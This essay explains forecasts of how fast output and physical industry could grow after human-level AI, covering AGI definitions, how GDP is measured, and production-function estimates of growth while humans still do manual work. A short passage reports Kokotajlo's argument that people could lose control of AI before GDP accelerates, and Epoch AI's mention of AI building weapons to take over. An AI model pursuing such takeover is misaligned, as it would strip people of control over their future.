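# From human-level AI to explosive physical growth: GDP, robots and the years between

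## What is being forecast: AGI, economic growth and physical growth

If AI did every job that a person could do from a laptop, it would write software, keep accounts, draft contracts and design new power stations for less than people used to charge. People would still have to drill the rock and mend the conveyor belts in the copper mines that supply those power stations, and to weld the casings, pour the concrete and pull the cable. Cheaper engineering would make firms want to build far more than before, but a limited number of construction crews would restrict how much they could build.

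A number of economists and AI researchers expect human-level AI to set off the fastest growth in history, but they disagree about what would grow and how soon. National income might accelerate while people still do the physical work, or it might hardly move until machines replace them. Mines, factories and power stations might then start doubling every year or two, or they might take decades to reach that pace. Forecasters disagree about how long it would take to get from AI that can do the thinking to industry that can multiply itself, and a good part of that disagreement comes from what they mean by "AGI" and "growth".

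### What counts as AGI

The most useful definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, for measuring the gap is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. The definition includes cost because an AI accountant at ten times an accountant's salary would displace almost nobody. It leaves out robots, so AGI can arrive years before a machine that can rewire a house, which makes it meaningful to ask how long the delay will be.

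According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), AGI first meant a computer that could do anything a human could, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind computing, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks that people do at a computer. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicitly mental standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. It scores systems across ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The paper cautions that this score does not directly predict automation, because it measures what educated people can generally do and not the specialised know-how of each trade. A system could score 100% and still lack what a refinery's process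 engineer knows. The expected wait between AGI and fast growth is therefore longer under this definition than under one that includes physical and trade skills.

*Taking AGI Literally*, an April 2026 page that Cunningham still marks as a draft, instead defines AGI as able to do every task that any human can do, including "physical tasks through a robot". This definition removes most of the robotics lag (the time between AGI and robots that can do most physical work, cheaply and in large numbers), because good enough robots must exist as soon as AGI does. Cunningham wonders how much of his disagreement with economists who expect less dramatic growth comes from definitions, and probably a fair amount does. But his growth calculation starts with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, doubling every year, and he bases that starting figure on the number of top-end AI chips likely to exist in 2030.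 The robots those AGIs need for physical work would still have to be built, which brings back some of the lag.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts from a definition of AGI based on cognitive work. He points out that doing every remote job already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that a system with those skills could operate machinery. Machines under human remote control have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, so he thinks the missing part was always the controller. If he is right, little research separates AGI from capable robots, and most of the remaining delay comes from manufacturing. Otherwise, a second research problem must be solved before the manufacturing can begin. Binder's definition leaves room to argue about whether that second problem exists,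 while Cunningham's hides the question.

Some writers avoid the term AGI. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed self-sufficient AI as a different milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI would be self-sufficient when AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, could keep making copies of themselves even if every human died. Because this milestone includes the whole physical supply chain, it comes near the end of the path from human-level AI to explosive physical growth, whereas AGI comes near the start. In a later post, Cotra notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take.

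A definition of AI can also eliminate the gap between the AI's arrival and rapid growth by including the growth. Cotra's older term "transformative AI", which Davidson takes as his starting point in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), means AI that makes the world economy grow by roughly 20–30% a year. It makes no sense to ask how long after transformative AI such growth would begin, because the growth is how one would know that the AI had arrived.

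### Two kinds of explosive growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Real GWP, which is corrected for inflation, grows by about 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

Davidson sets the threshold for explosive economic growth at 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires real gross world product in a year to exceed 130% of its maximum over all previous years. This excludes recoveries. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 60 and it rose to 84 the next year, output would have grown by 40% but would still be below its earlier level. The paper also defines output as competent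 statistical agencies would measure it, including new products, so its claims about explosive economic growth are claims about an official statistic.

Percentages of this size are hard to picture, and doubling times are easier. If output grows by a fraction r each year, it doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

years. At 30% that is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. At 3% it is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. Some models give a continuous growth rate g instead, one that compounds at every moment, and then the doubling time is simply 0.693 / g.

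Converting forecasts to annual growth rates distinguishes public predictions that sound alike. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several from people in the AI industry: 10–15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and "economic doublings", or 100% a year, from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Moll and Imas think rates above 10% are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Elon Musk predicted that the world economy would more than double in under ten years, which NDTV Profit (2026) reported under the headline *AI + Robots Equals To Over 100% Growth In Global Economy*. The 100% in that headline is growth over the whole period, and doubling in ten years takes only 7.2% a year.

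| Prediction | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, for 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Musk | at least 7.2% | under 10 years |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Douglas | 100% | 1 year |

Only the last two rows count as explosive, and then only if the growth is worldwide; Moll and Imas are writing about advanced economies.

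Explosive physical growth means that the total output of physical things, such as energy, materials, machines and robots, doubles every few years or faster. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call it an "industrial explosion" when automated factories drive this growth by building more automated factories. One fast-growing industry is not enough. They put the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years, about 12% a year, but heavy industry as a whole did not double in that time. Explosive economic growth, at 30% a year, would be about as fast as explosive physical growth, but the two need not happen together, because GDP weights goods by their prices and prices would shift a great deal.

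The time an automated economy takes to double is also different from the wait before growth becomes that fast. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, but in the same essay today's economy would take several years to double for the first time, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet.

### The chain from one to the other

Between the laptop economy of the opening and an industry that multiplies itself lie several developments that forecasters often run together.

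1. Cognitive automation. AI takes over the work people do at a computer, including the research, design and management behind physical production.
2. Faster economic growth. Output rises because thinking has become cheap, while people go on doing the manual work. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct much of that work too, advising each worker in real time through a phone's camera and microphone.
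3. Capable robots. Machines can do most physical jobs about as well as people can. A handful of prototypes would be enough to show it.
4. Mass production of robots. Factories turn them out by the million, at a price that makes hiring people the expensive option.
5. Self-expanding industry. Robots build and run the mines, power plants and factories that make more robots. No single robot has to copy itself; a whole network of factories does it collectively. With full automation, the state in which AI and machines do all the work of production, the supply of workers stops limiting growth.
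6. Molecular manufacturing. Machines that place atoms or molecules precisely build objects from the bottom up. Davidson and Hadshar put it last, on the grounds that smaller machines can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do.

Explosive physical growth would normally start with self-expanding industry. But explosive economic growth might start while people still do the manual work, or only once robots arrive, or it might never appear in the official figures.

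These developments need not come in strict order. Binder notes that language models already run robot arms and fly drones, so robots are improving while AI still can't do all office work. People will build the first large batches of robots, and he thinks factories might take on more human workers during the boom. The second development might barely happen if cheap cognitive work by AI adds little to output without more physical labor. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI could quickly invent advanced nanotechnology before any large build-up of robot factories. Physical growth also feeds back into AI, because more industry means more energy and chips. People could also stop the process partway, by law or by preference.

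### How the question developed

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, sent an early version of the analysis to a mailing list. In the full paper of 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard growth model and let machines substitute for workers. The steady growth rate in his model is

g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is the growth of the human population (1.5%) and c is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35%, a halving every two years). The other letters measure how much each input matters to output: α for labour (0.25), β for ordinary capital (0.5) and γ for computers (0.02). These values give growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling every 16 years. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ. Workers now get cheaper as fast as computers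 do, the economy can make as many as it wants, and the formula gives 45%, a doubling every 18 months. (This is a continuous rate; output would rise by 57% from one year to the next.) If people keep a small set of jobs for themselves, with a weight of 0.05, the doubling takes 27 months.

Hanson showed that ordinary economic assumptions, without runaway invention, can produce tenfold faster growth. But his model has no gap between human-level AI and explosive physical growth to measure. Machine intelligence comes in gradually as computers get cheaper, with no date of arrival, and every new machine worker is available immediately. Hanson also prices a robot bricklayer like a computer, so its body gets cheaper as fast as chips do.

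Davidson examined long-run economic growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The doubling time fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23. He favours explaining this acceleration by a feedback loop in which more ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since. AI systems that can substitute for people would restore the loop. He found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

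Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, systematically weighed nine objections to explosive growth, from regulation to people's taste for human-made goods. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In one of their models, growth passes 30% a year even without technical progress if building one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. At an investment share of 20%, the limit is about $15,000, close to their rough estimate of the cost of hardware with the computing power of a human brain. That cost covers only chips and electricity and, as with Cunningham's 100 million AGIs, doesn't include robot bodies.

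Davidson and Hadshar (2025) distinguish the industrial explosion from the "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement. They argue that the industrial explosion would start later and run more slowly at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had used "industrial explosion" as a section title two months earlier, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Davidson and Hadshar added a sequence of physical stages and the idea of measuring progress by how long the world's robots take to double in number.

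Binder then replaced the rough estimates with industrial statistics. His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised in May 2026, and the August essay both use input-output tables, the official record of what each industry buys from every other. From these he computes the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could expand if it reinvested everything, taking into account the robots and computers it would need. He concludes that economists who expect only a few extra percentage points of growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology. He does not translate his result into GDP, because GDP depends on prices, and machines that make more machines would drive down the price of nearly everything they produced.

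## Why GDP and physical output can grow at different speeds

Statisticians can't add tonnes of steel to haircuts, so they calculate GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of the quantities of different goods and services, giving more weight to those people spend more on. If steel becomes so cheap that it accounts for very little spending, even an enormous increase in steel production will barely move the average.

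### How statisticians calculate real growth

Written as a formula, the growth rate is

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

where g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good, σ₁ is that good's share of total spending, and so on through the list. Take an economy that spends 10% of its money on machines and 90% on services. If the output of machines doubles in a year and services grow by 2%, measured growth is

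0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 2% = 11.8%.

Now suppose machines get so cheap that they make up only 5% of spending. If their output doubles again, and services again grow by 2%, the result is

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.9%.

The second doubling adds twice as many machines as the first, but measured growth is two-fifths lower.

Machines lose weight in GDP only if their price falls enough to outweigh the growth in their output. If their output doubles, their price has to fall by about three-quarters relative to services for their share to halve. If it falls by only half, their share stays about the same. The effect therefore depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper, and sometimes they buy a lot more. Equipment and software got cheaper very quickly in the US between 1950 and 2000, relative to everything else, yet their share of GDP rose from about 6% to about 10%, according to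 *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones, 2002). The early years of a robot boom could look similar. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the prices of physical goods at first. The fastest-growing goods would then gain weight, and GDP would reflect more of the boom than it would later on.

When prices change a lot within a year, measured growth also depends on which prices are used as weights. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that makes three units of apples and three of brass, each selling for $1. A better way to make brass then cuts its price to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it. At the old prices, output has tripled from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has risen 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Wentworth took recent prices to be the usual choice and concluded that real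 GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

The official US method gives brass more weight. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), from the handbook of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explains that the agency calculates growth at both years' prices, multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root. For apples and brass that gives √(3 × 1.36), or about 2, so output roughly doubles. In the machine economy, if the share drops from 10% to 5% during the year of the first doubling, growth comes out at about 8%. The agency then multiplies the yearly results together, which economists call chaining. Wentworth's conclusion is too strong for a single year of upheaval, but it becomes more accurate if brass keeps getting cheaper and people have all the brass they want.

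Jones illustrates chaining with an economy that always spends half its income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year and the orange harvest never changes. At the first year's prices, measured growth rises towards 10% because oranges make up a shrinking share of output. With chaining, it is 5% every year. In 1998, during the dot-com boom, US growth was just under 4% by the chained measure and 6.6% at fixed 1992 prices.

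### New goods can slow measured growth

Economists have long complained that GDP leaves out housework and undercounts free software. Better surveys could in principle fix those gaps. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if statisticians measured everything perfectly.

In his example, people at first have only food, and the quantity of food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once performances are common, their number grows by 1% a year. People can get only so much enjoyment from food, and only so much from music. Because the quantity of food grows faster, an extra meal loses value faster than an extra concert, and people shift their spending to concerts. GDP growth falls from 5% to 3% when quartets take half of all spending, and eventually to 1% when they take nearly all of it, even though everyone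 has as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well.

Suppose the quartets then disappear, leaving people with only the food. Losing the quartets counts as negative growth, so real GDP falls further. It ends up lower than in a country that has the same amount of food but never had quartets. Real GDP therefore depends on how an economy reached its current output as well as on the output itself.

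On Epoch AI's podcast, Trammell gave a version with more familiar products. He described a second United States that matches the real one atom for atom in 1950 and again in 2025, but gets the iPhone in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Its total real growth over those 75 years could be different. Trammell says one could get any growth figure by rearranging the years in between freely enough.

GDP avoids these problems under strict conditions. Everyone must have the same preferences, those preferences must not change, and they must be homothetic, which means that people divide their budget among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. One can then describe everybody's preferences with a single function U of the quantities consumed, for which doubling every quantity doubles U. Let xᵢ be the quantity of good i and Uᵢ the extra U from one more unit of it. Shoppers adjust their purchases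 until prices are proportional to the Uᵢ, so a good's share of spending equals Uᵢxᵢ/U, and

g = Σ (Uᵢxᵢ / U) gᵢ = (dU/dt) / U.

Measured growth is then exactly the growth of U. Since U depends only on what people have now, the order in which they got it can't matter. Real preferences aren't like this, because the share of spending that goes to food falls from almost everything for a starving person to almost nothing for a billionaire.

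One commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argues that GDP's price weights are the right ones over short periods. If extra brass is still worth a lot to people, its price will hold up and it will keep adding to GDP; if they have all the brass they want, more of it shouldn't add to GDP. This is a good argument for comparing 2026 with 2027, but it helps much less in comparing 2026 with a year in which people spend most of their money on things not yet invented.

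AGI might bring many new products, and Trammell gives two reasons why their output could grow more slowly than that of older goods. First, research is divided among more goods. If a fixed group of researchers can raise the output of a single good by 5% a year, and they divide their time among five goods, each grows by 1%, and so does GDP. People may still be better off with the five goods. Second, producers often learn by making things, and they make very little of a new product while it is expensive.

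He also builds a model in which the output of every good eventually becomes unlimited and GDP growth never changes. By the time the output of a good explodes, people no longer pay for it, so it has no weight in GDP growth. Books work a little like this. Anyone can already open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books, which are scarce while they are new. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) explains the steady growth of real GDP in a related way. In its account, a constant number of new goods arrives in each period, and quantity, quality and variety don't need to rise exponentially.

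Some evidence supports the pattern these models rely on. Trammell cites the economist James Bessen, who found that several important kinds of goods took a growing share of spending as they became more abundant, and then a shrinking one. This doesn't show that the rise and fall explains why GDP growth is steady. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth*, a LessWrong post that works through a simple version of that idea, says its author could find no quantitative study of it.

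In 2025 Trammell himself wrote that he did not consider this effect a very strong reason to expect slow GDP growth after full automation, and that new goods could just as well grow faster than old ones. On the podcast he said it would be "pretty weird" if the effect kept GDP growth near today's rate indefinitely, though it might hide a transformation for a while.

His odds from August 2026 point the same way. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently limits GDP before its growth has risen more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, he sees a one-in-four chance that growth stays below the same mark for other reasons. Together these make

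1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2,

or even odds that growth peaks at no more than about ten times today's rate, which is roughly the threshold for explosive economic growth. Most of that half comes from the things in fixed supply. New goods share the remaining sixth with regulation and slow adoption. The other half of his distribution includes growth rates millions of times higher than today's, so the argument makes GDP harder to predict without making slow growth the likely outcome.

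Going back to fixed prices would remove the dependence on order. At 2026 prices, almost any industrial explosion would count as explosive economic growth. But as Trammell points out, so would turning the oceans into orange juice, even though most people would gain only free orange juice.

### GDP can also grow without more steel or electricity

GDP can also grow faster than physical output. Suppose services and software make up 70% of spending and AI helps people produce 20% more of them in a year, while factories, mines and farms produce exactly what they did before. GDP would grow by 14%. The AI would need some new data centres and the electricity to run them, but the tonnage of steel and cement produced might barely change.

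Quality has a similar effect. BEA mostly measures spending and converts it into quantities by dividing by a price index, which it generally adjusts for changes in quality. If hospitals spend $100 million on scanners in each of two years, and statisticians judge that the price of a scanner of given quality fell by 20% between them, real output rises by 25%, even if the factory shipped the same number of scanners with the same amount of metal in each. AI could produce a lot of such growth by improving the designs and software of machines that people were going to build anyway.

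How long such growth lasts depends on the same weights that shrink the contribution of cheap machines. If AI makes legal advice nearly free and people want only a little more of it, spending on lawyers collapses and further improvements in legal advice add little to measured growth. Products that start out free may never add much. Another commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a pill that adds 30 healthy years to people's lives and sells for next to nothing from the first day. It would contribute little to GDP directly and could even lower it by reducing the need for hospital care. Economists working on a measure called GDP-B try to include such benefits by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. Official growth figures leave these estimates out, so a boom in cheap cognitive work could be larger than GDP shows.

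### What physical yardsticks miss

The upheaval in prices is one reason Binder leaves his results in physical terms. Another is that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it sells for. For example, a thousand drones are equally dangerous whether they cost $500 or $5,000 each.

There are several ways to measure how much gets built, and they don't always agree.

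| Yardstick | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy production | The scale of industry and how fast it uses up resources | Gains in efficiency, and whether the power runs factories or data centres |
| Number of robots | How much physical work machines could take over | What each robot can do, and automated machines that nobody counts as robots, such as driverless delivery vans |
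| Industrial output | The capacity to build more factories, weapons or houses | Changes in the mix of goods, and services |
| Dates of particular technologies | Events that matter in themselves, such as a new weapon or a cure | How many people can make the thing, and at what cost |

Binder's model of the build-out shows how far growth rates can diverge. He calculates that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because it starts from a large base and power stations need a lot of capital. Over the first few years, robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes ten doublings. A forecaster who counts robots would therefore date the start of the explosion years earlier than one who measures electricity generation.

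Using industrial output as a compromise brings back the problem of weights. Adding up tonnes would make gravel more important than computer chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses dollars as a stand-in for physical units, because nobody could track millions of separate products, and warns against taking its dollar shares too literally. This has little effect on Binder's main result, because every industry grows at the same rate in the fully automated economy he models. If every output grows by 60%, so does any weighted average of them. But during the transition to that economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% to 17.1% of output and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, so the growth of "industrial output" would depend on how much weight a machine tool gets relative to a restaurant meal or a tonne of cement.

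Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that, instead of relying on a single index, researchers pick particular technologies and estimate how long each would take under stated assumptions about AI. GDP, it argues, is a poor proxy for what people most want to know about the future. If AGI multiplied world GDP by a hundred, that figure wouldn't tell us whether people had settled other star systems or learned to upload their brains, or whether AI systems could build the weapons or nanotechnology to take over the world.

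Epoch AI points out that a few people have predicted inventions correctly. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later, in 1944. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and that showing a technology to be feasible is easier than saying when it will exist. The second limitation matters a good deal for estimating the number of years between AGI and explosive growth, since even a correct calculation like Tsiolkovsky's gave no date.

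Particular events can also matter more than any measure of output. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo argues that people could permanently lose control of AI before the world economy speeds up. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might still find it worth the price. He compares this with European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The analogy is loose, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on it. But the physical measures would not have shown this shift in power any better than GDP in 1700, because the great expansion of coal and iron production had not started either.

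## How far output could rise while humans still do the physical work

Once AI can do any job done at a computer, the supply of cognitive work can grow as fast as companies add chips and improve software, while the number of people doing physical work barely changes. How much more an economy could then produce depends mostly on how well the extra cognitive work can make up for the shortage of physical labor.

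### A production function for thinking and physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, split the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which has to happen on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical. A simplified version of their formula is

Y = [s × P^ρ + (1 − s) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

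where Y is output, P is physical work and C is cognitive work, all set to 1 today. The weight s is the share of income that physical work earns today. The exponent ρ captures how easily one kind of work replaces the other, and economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

The elasticity measures how much firms shift toward whichever kind of work becomes relatively cheaper. If cognitive work gets 1% cheaper relative to physical work and firms use 1% more of it per hour of physical work, the elasticity is 1 and cognitive work keeps its share of spending. If they use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5 and the share shrinks. Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* gives historical examples of an elasticity below 1, in farming, and above 1, in British textiles during the Industrial Revolution. Both industries became far more productive, but farming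 shrank to 1–2% of US GDP while textiles grew as a share of the British economy.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/P + 1/C).

Ten times as much cognitive work then raises output by 82%. A thousand times as much raises it by 99.8%, and no amount can more than double it. Better plans save builders time and reduce wasted material, but they can at most halve the physical work each house takes.

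At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which with equal weights is Y = √(P × C). Output then has no ceiling. If cognitive work doubled every year while physical work stayed constant, output would grow by 41% a year.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | With 1,000 times | With unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
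| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

(Equal weights; today's output is 1.)

Taken literally, the Cobb-Douglas row implies that one carpenter with enough good advice could build a city. Kording and Marinescu think physical limits rule this out. In an essay for general readers, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they draw a comparison with baseball, where even an infinitely clever batter would miss balls that are out of reach. This is a good argument against an elasticity of 1 or more at the extreme, but it doesn't establish whether the ceiling is twice today's output or fifty times.

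### Which elasticity is realistic?

Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so researchers borrow estimates for capital and labour. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, an estimate of how easily machines and workers replace each other in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. The analogy is loose, because labour also includes physical work such as welding. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy as a whole. With equal weights, the bottom of that range caps output at less than 2 times its starting level and the top caps it at about 100 times, so the range would tell us little about the ceiling even if the analogy were perfect.

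Epoch AI takes 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound for the elasticity, based on studies of how people trade off food against everything else, and prefers much higher values. It bases this partly on the pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to working from home but output fell by only about 9%. Fitting the formula to these data gives an elasticity of 12.9, which Epoch AI says to treat with great caution. I would put almost no weight on this estimate, because the pandemic mostly changed where people did cognitive work, not how much of it they did relative to physical work. The switch was also limited to jobs that could be done from home.

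Its other proxy, the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour, is better. A meta-analysis of 72 studies found that most estimates lie between 1 and 3, and suggested a true value near 4 after correcting for publication bias. But plenty of skilled work is physical, and these studies observed fairly small changes in the mix of workers. Software can replace most of the in-person work at an accountancy firm but not at a bricklaying firm. As cognitive work gets cheaper, the easy replacements run out and more of the remaining work resembles bricklaying. An elasticity that is high today could therefore drop below 1 long before cognitive work has grown a thousandfold.

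The history of computers fits a low elasticity. Computing power became enormously cheaper, but Kording and Marinescu cite estimates that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to growth, even at its peak. However, computers did only a narrow range of cognitive tasks, and people still had to decide what to compute and how to use the results. AGI would remove that bottleneck, so the computer era probably understates how much AGI could raise growth.

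The same problem affects a more elaborate forecast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a long list of tasks that are all "weak links", so even an infinite amount of some of them gives finite output. They calibrate the model on US data since 1950 and find that faster automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than steady growth would have. They call these numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks had been automated in the past. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model has no digital workers, whose number could grow through investment, and that better machines might make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks. The forecast assumes that automation speeds up gradually from its historical pace, so it doesn't estimate what would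 happen if AI took over every remote job within a few years.

### What displaced office workers add

The ceilings above assume that nobody changes jobs. If AI does all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it can pick up tools. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for the case in which everyone moves to the tasks that AI can't do. If those tasks are a fraction f of the total, output rises by a factor of

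(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If people still do half of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output quadruples. It doubles because cognitive work no longer limits it, and doubles again because twice as many people do the physical work. If people do only a tenth of tasks, output rises a hundredfold.

AGI without robots would leave humans far more than the tenth of tasks assumed in the hundredfold figure. Epoch AI had a language model classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. If every displaced worker moves to the other 66%, the formula gives 2.3 times today's output. In its pessimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that half of them move, which gives 1.9 times, or roughly a doubling of GDP. In its optimistic case, with an elasticity of 10, GDP grows more than tenfold.

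Erdil and Besiroglu call gains like these "level effects", meaning that output rises once to a higher level and then goes back to growing at its old rate. They distinguish these from growth effects, in which the faster growth lasts. With a fixed number of people doing physical work and an elasticity below 1, output can keep growing quickly only if each person keeps getting more productive.

### AI research could make hands more productive

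Better tools and methods raise the amount a worker can get done in an hour. If B is that amount, physical work becomes B × P. With unlimited thinking, equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2 × B × P, so it grows as fast as B does. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the growth of technology that makes labour more productive at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution, whereas explosive growth would need 30%.

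They examine what happens if AI automates research while people still do the production. In the model they use, technology A improves at a rate proportional to

R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. For the economy as a whole, one well-known estimate puts λ/β at about a third. A thousandfold increase in research would then eventually make technology about ten times as productive as it would otherwise have been, since the cube root of 1,000 is 10. Automating research also raises long-run growth in this model, but only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

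Growth could be much faster in the short run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that AI software as efficient as the human brain could run about 10 million virtual researchers on the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the chips' total computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If all of that capacity went into research and the trend held, research effort would rise a thousandfold in a little over eight years. A tenfold gain in productivity over a decade would mean growth of 26% a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth, though the model doesn't imply that the gain would come that quickly.

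Returns to research could be as high as 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, compared with one third for the whole economy. If returns were that high in all research, automating it would be enough to make growth explosive. But cheaper chips and better software mostly add to the supply of thinking, which is already plentiful in this scenario. Physical work is scarce, and making it more productive requires better cranes, drills and prefabricated walls, for which the economy-wide figure is probably a better guide. People would also have to build the new equipment. Trammell and Korinek add that technology may depend on learning by doing, in which case a million virtual Einsteins would run out of useful data from the real world.

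### AI as foreman: the tenfold estimate

People could also get more done with the tools they already have. In the first stage of the industrial explosion Forethought describes, AI systems advise individual workers, redesign how whole factories run and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold: 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from more people in manual jobs, which multiply to 12 before rounding down. They present this as a rough estimate of a one-time gain, and each factor has problems.

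**More productive workers (2x).** The evidence is that US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, and that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. The top of the pay range is double the bottom but only a third above the midpoint of $19.50, and pay also reflects local living costs, seniority and how unpleasant the job is. The output figures are more relevant, but some of the best workers are faster because they are stronger or have twenty years of practice, which instructions through an earpiece can't give others. Where a conveyor belt sets the pace, a better worker may not produce any more. A gain of a third to a half seems easier to defend than a doubling, unless AI finds methods that even the best workers don't know, which Davidson and Hadshar think it might.

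**Better-run firms (3x).** Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, but part of that gap comes from newer machines, which good advice doesn't supply. Part may also come from better workers, which the estimate already includes. Productive firms also tend to be large. If the typical employee already works at a firm 1.5 times as productive as the average firm, bringing every firm up to the top level would only double output. Still, management must explain some of the gap, and AI could spread good management faster than business schools have. I'd guess this would raise output by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

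**More manual workers (2x).** Whether the number of manual workers could double depends on what counts as manual. Kording and Marinescu report that about 30% of US workers need to use their feet or legs for their jobs, while 44% work in manual occupations. Doubling the first group would require moving 43% of all other workers into it, and doubling the second would require moving 79%. There aren't enough workers to double all in-person work. A study that Epoch AI cites found that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home. Moving everyone in those jobs to in-person work would raise the in-person workforce from 63% to 100% of the total, or 1.6x, and moving half of them would raise it 1.3x.

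The new workers would also need machines to work with. In a Cobb-Douglas production function with a two-thirds weight on labour, like the one Cunningham uses, doubling the number of workers without adding machines raises output by only 59%. Night shifts would help, because many machines stand idle after hours.

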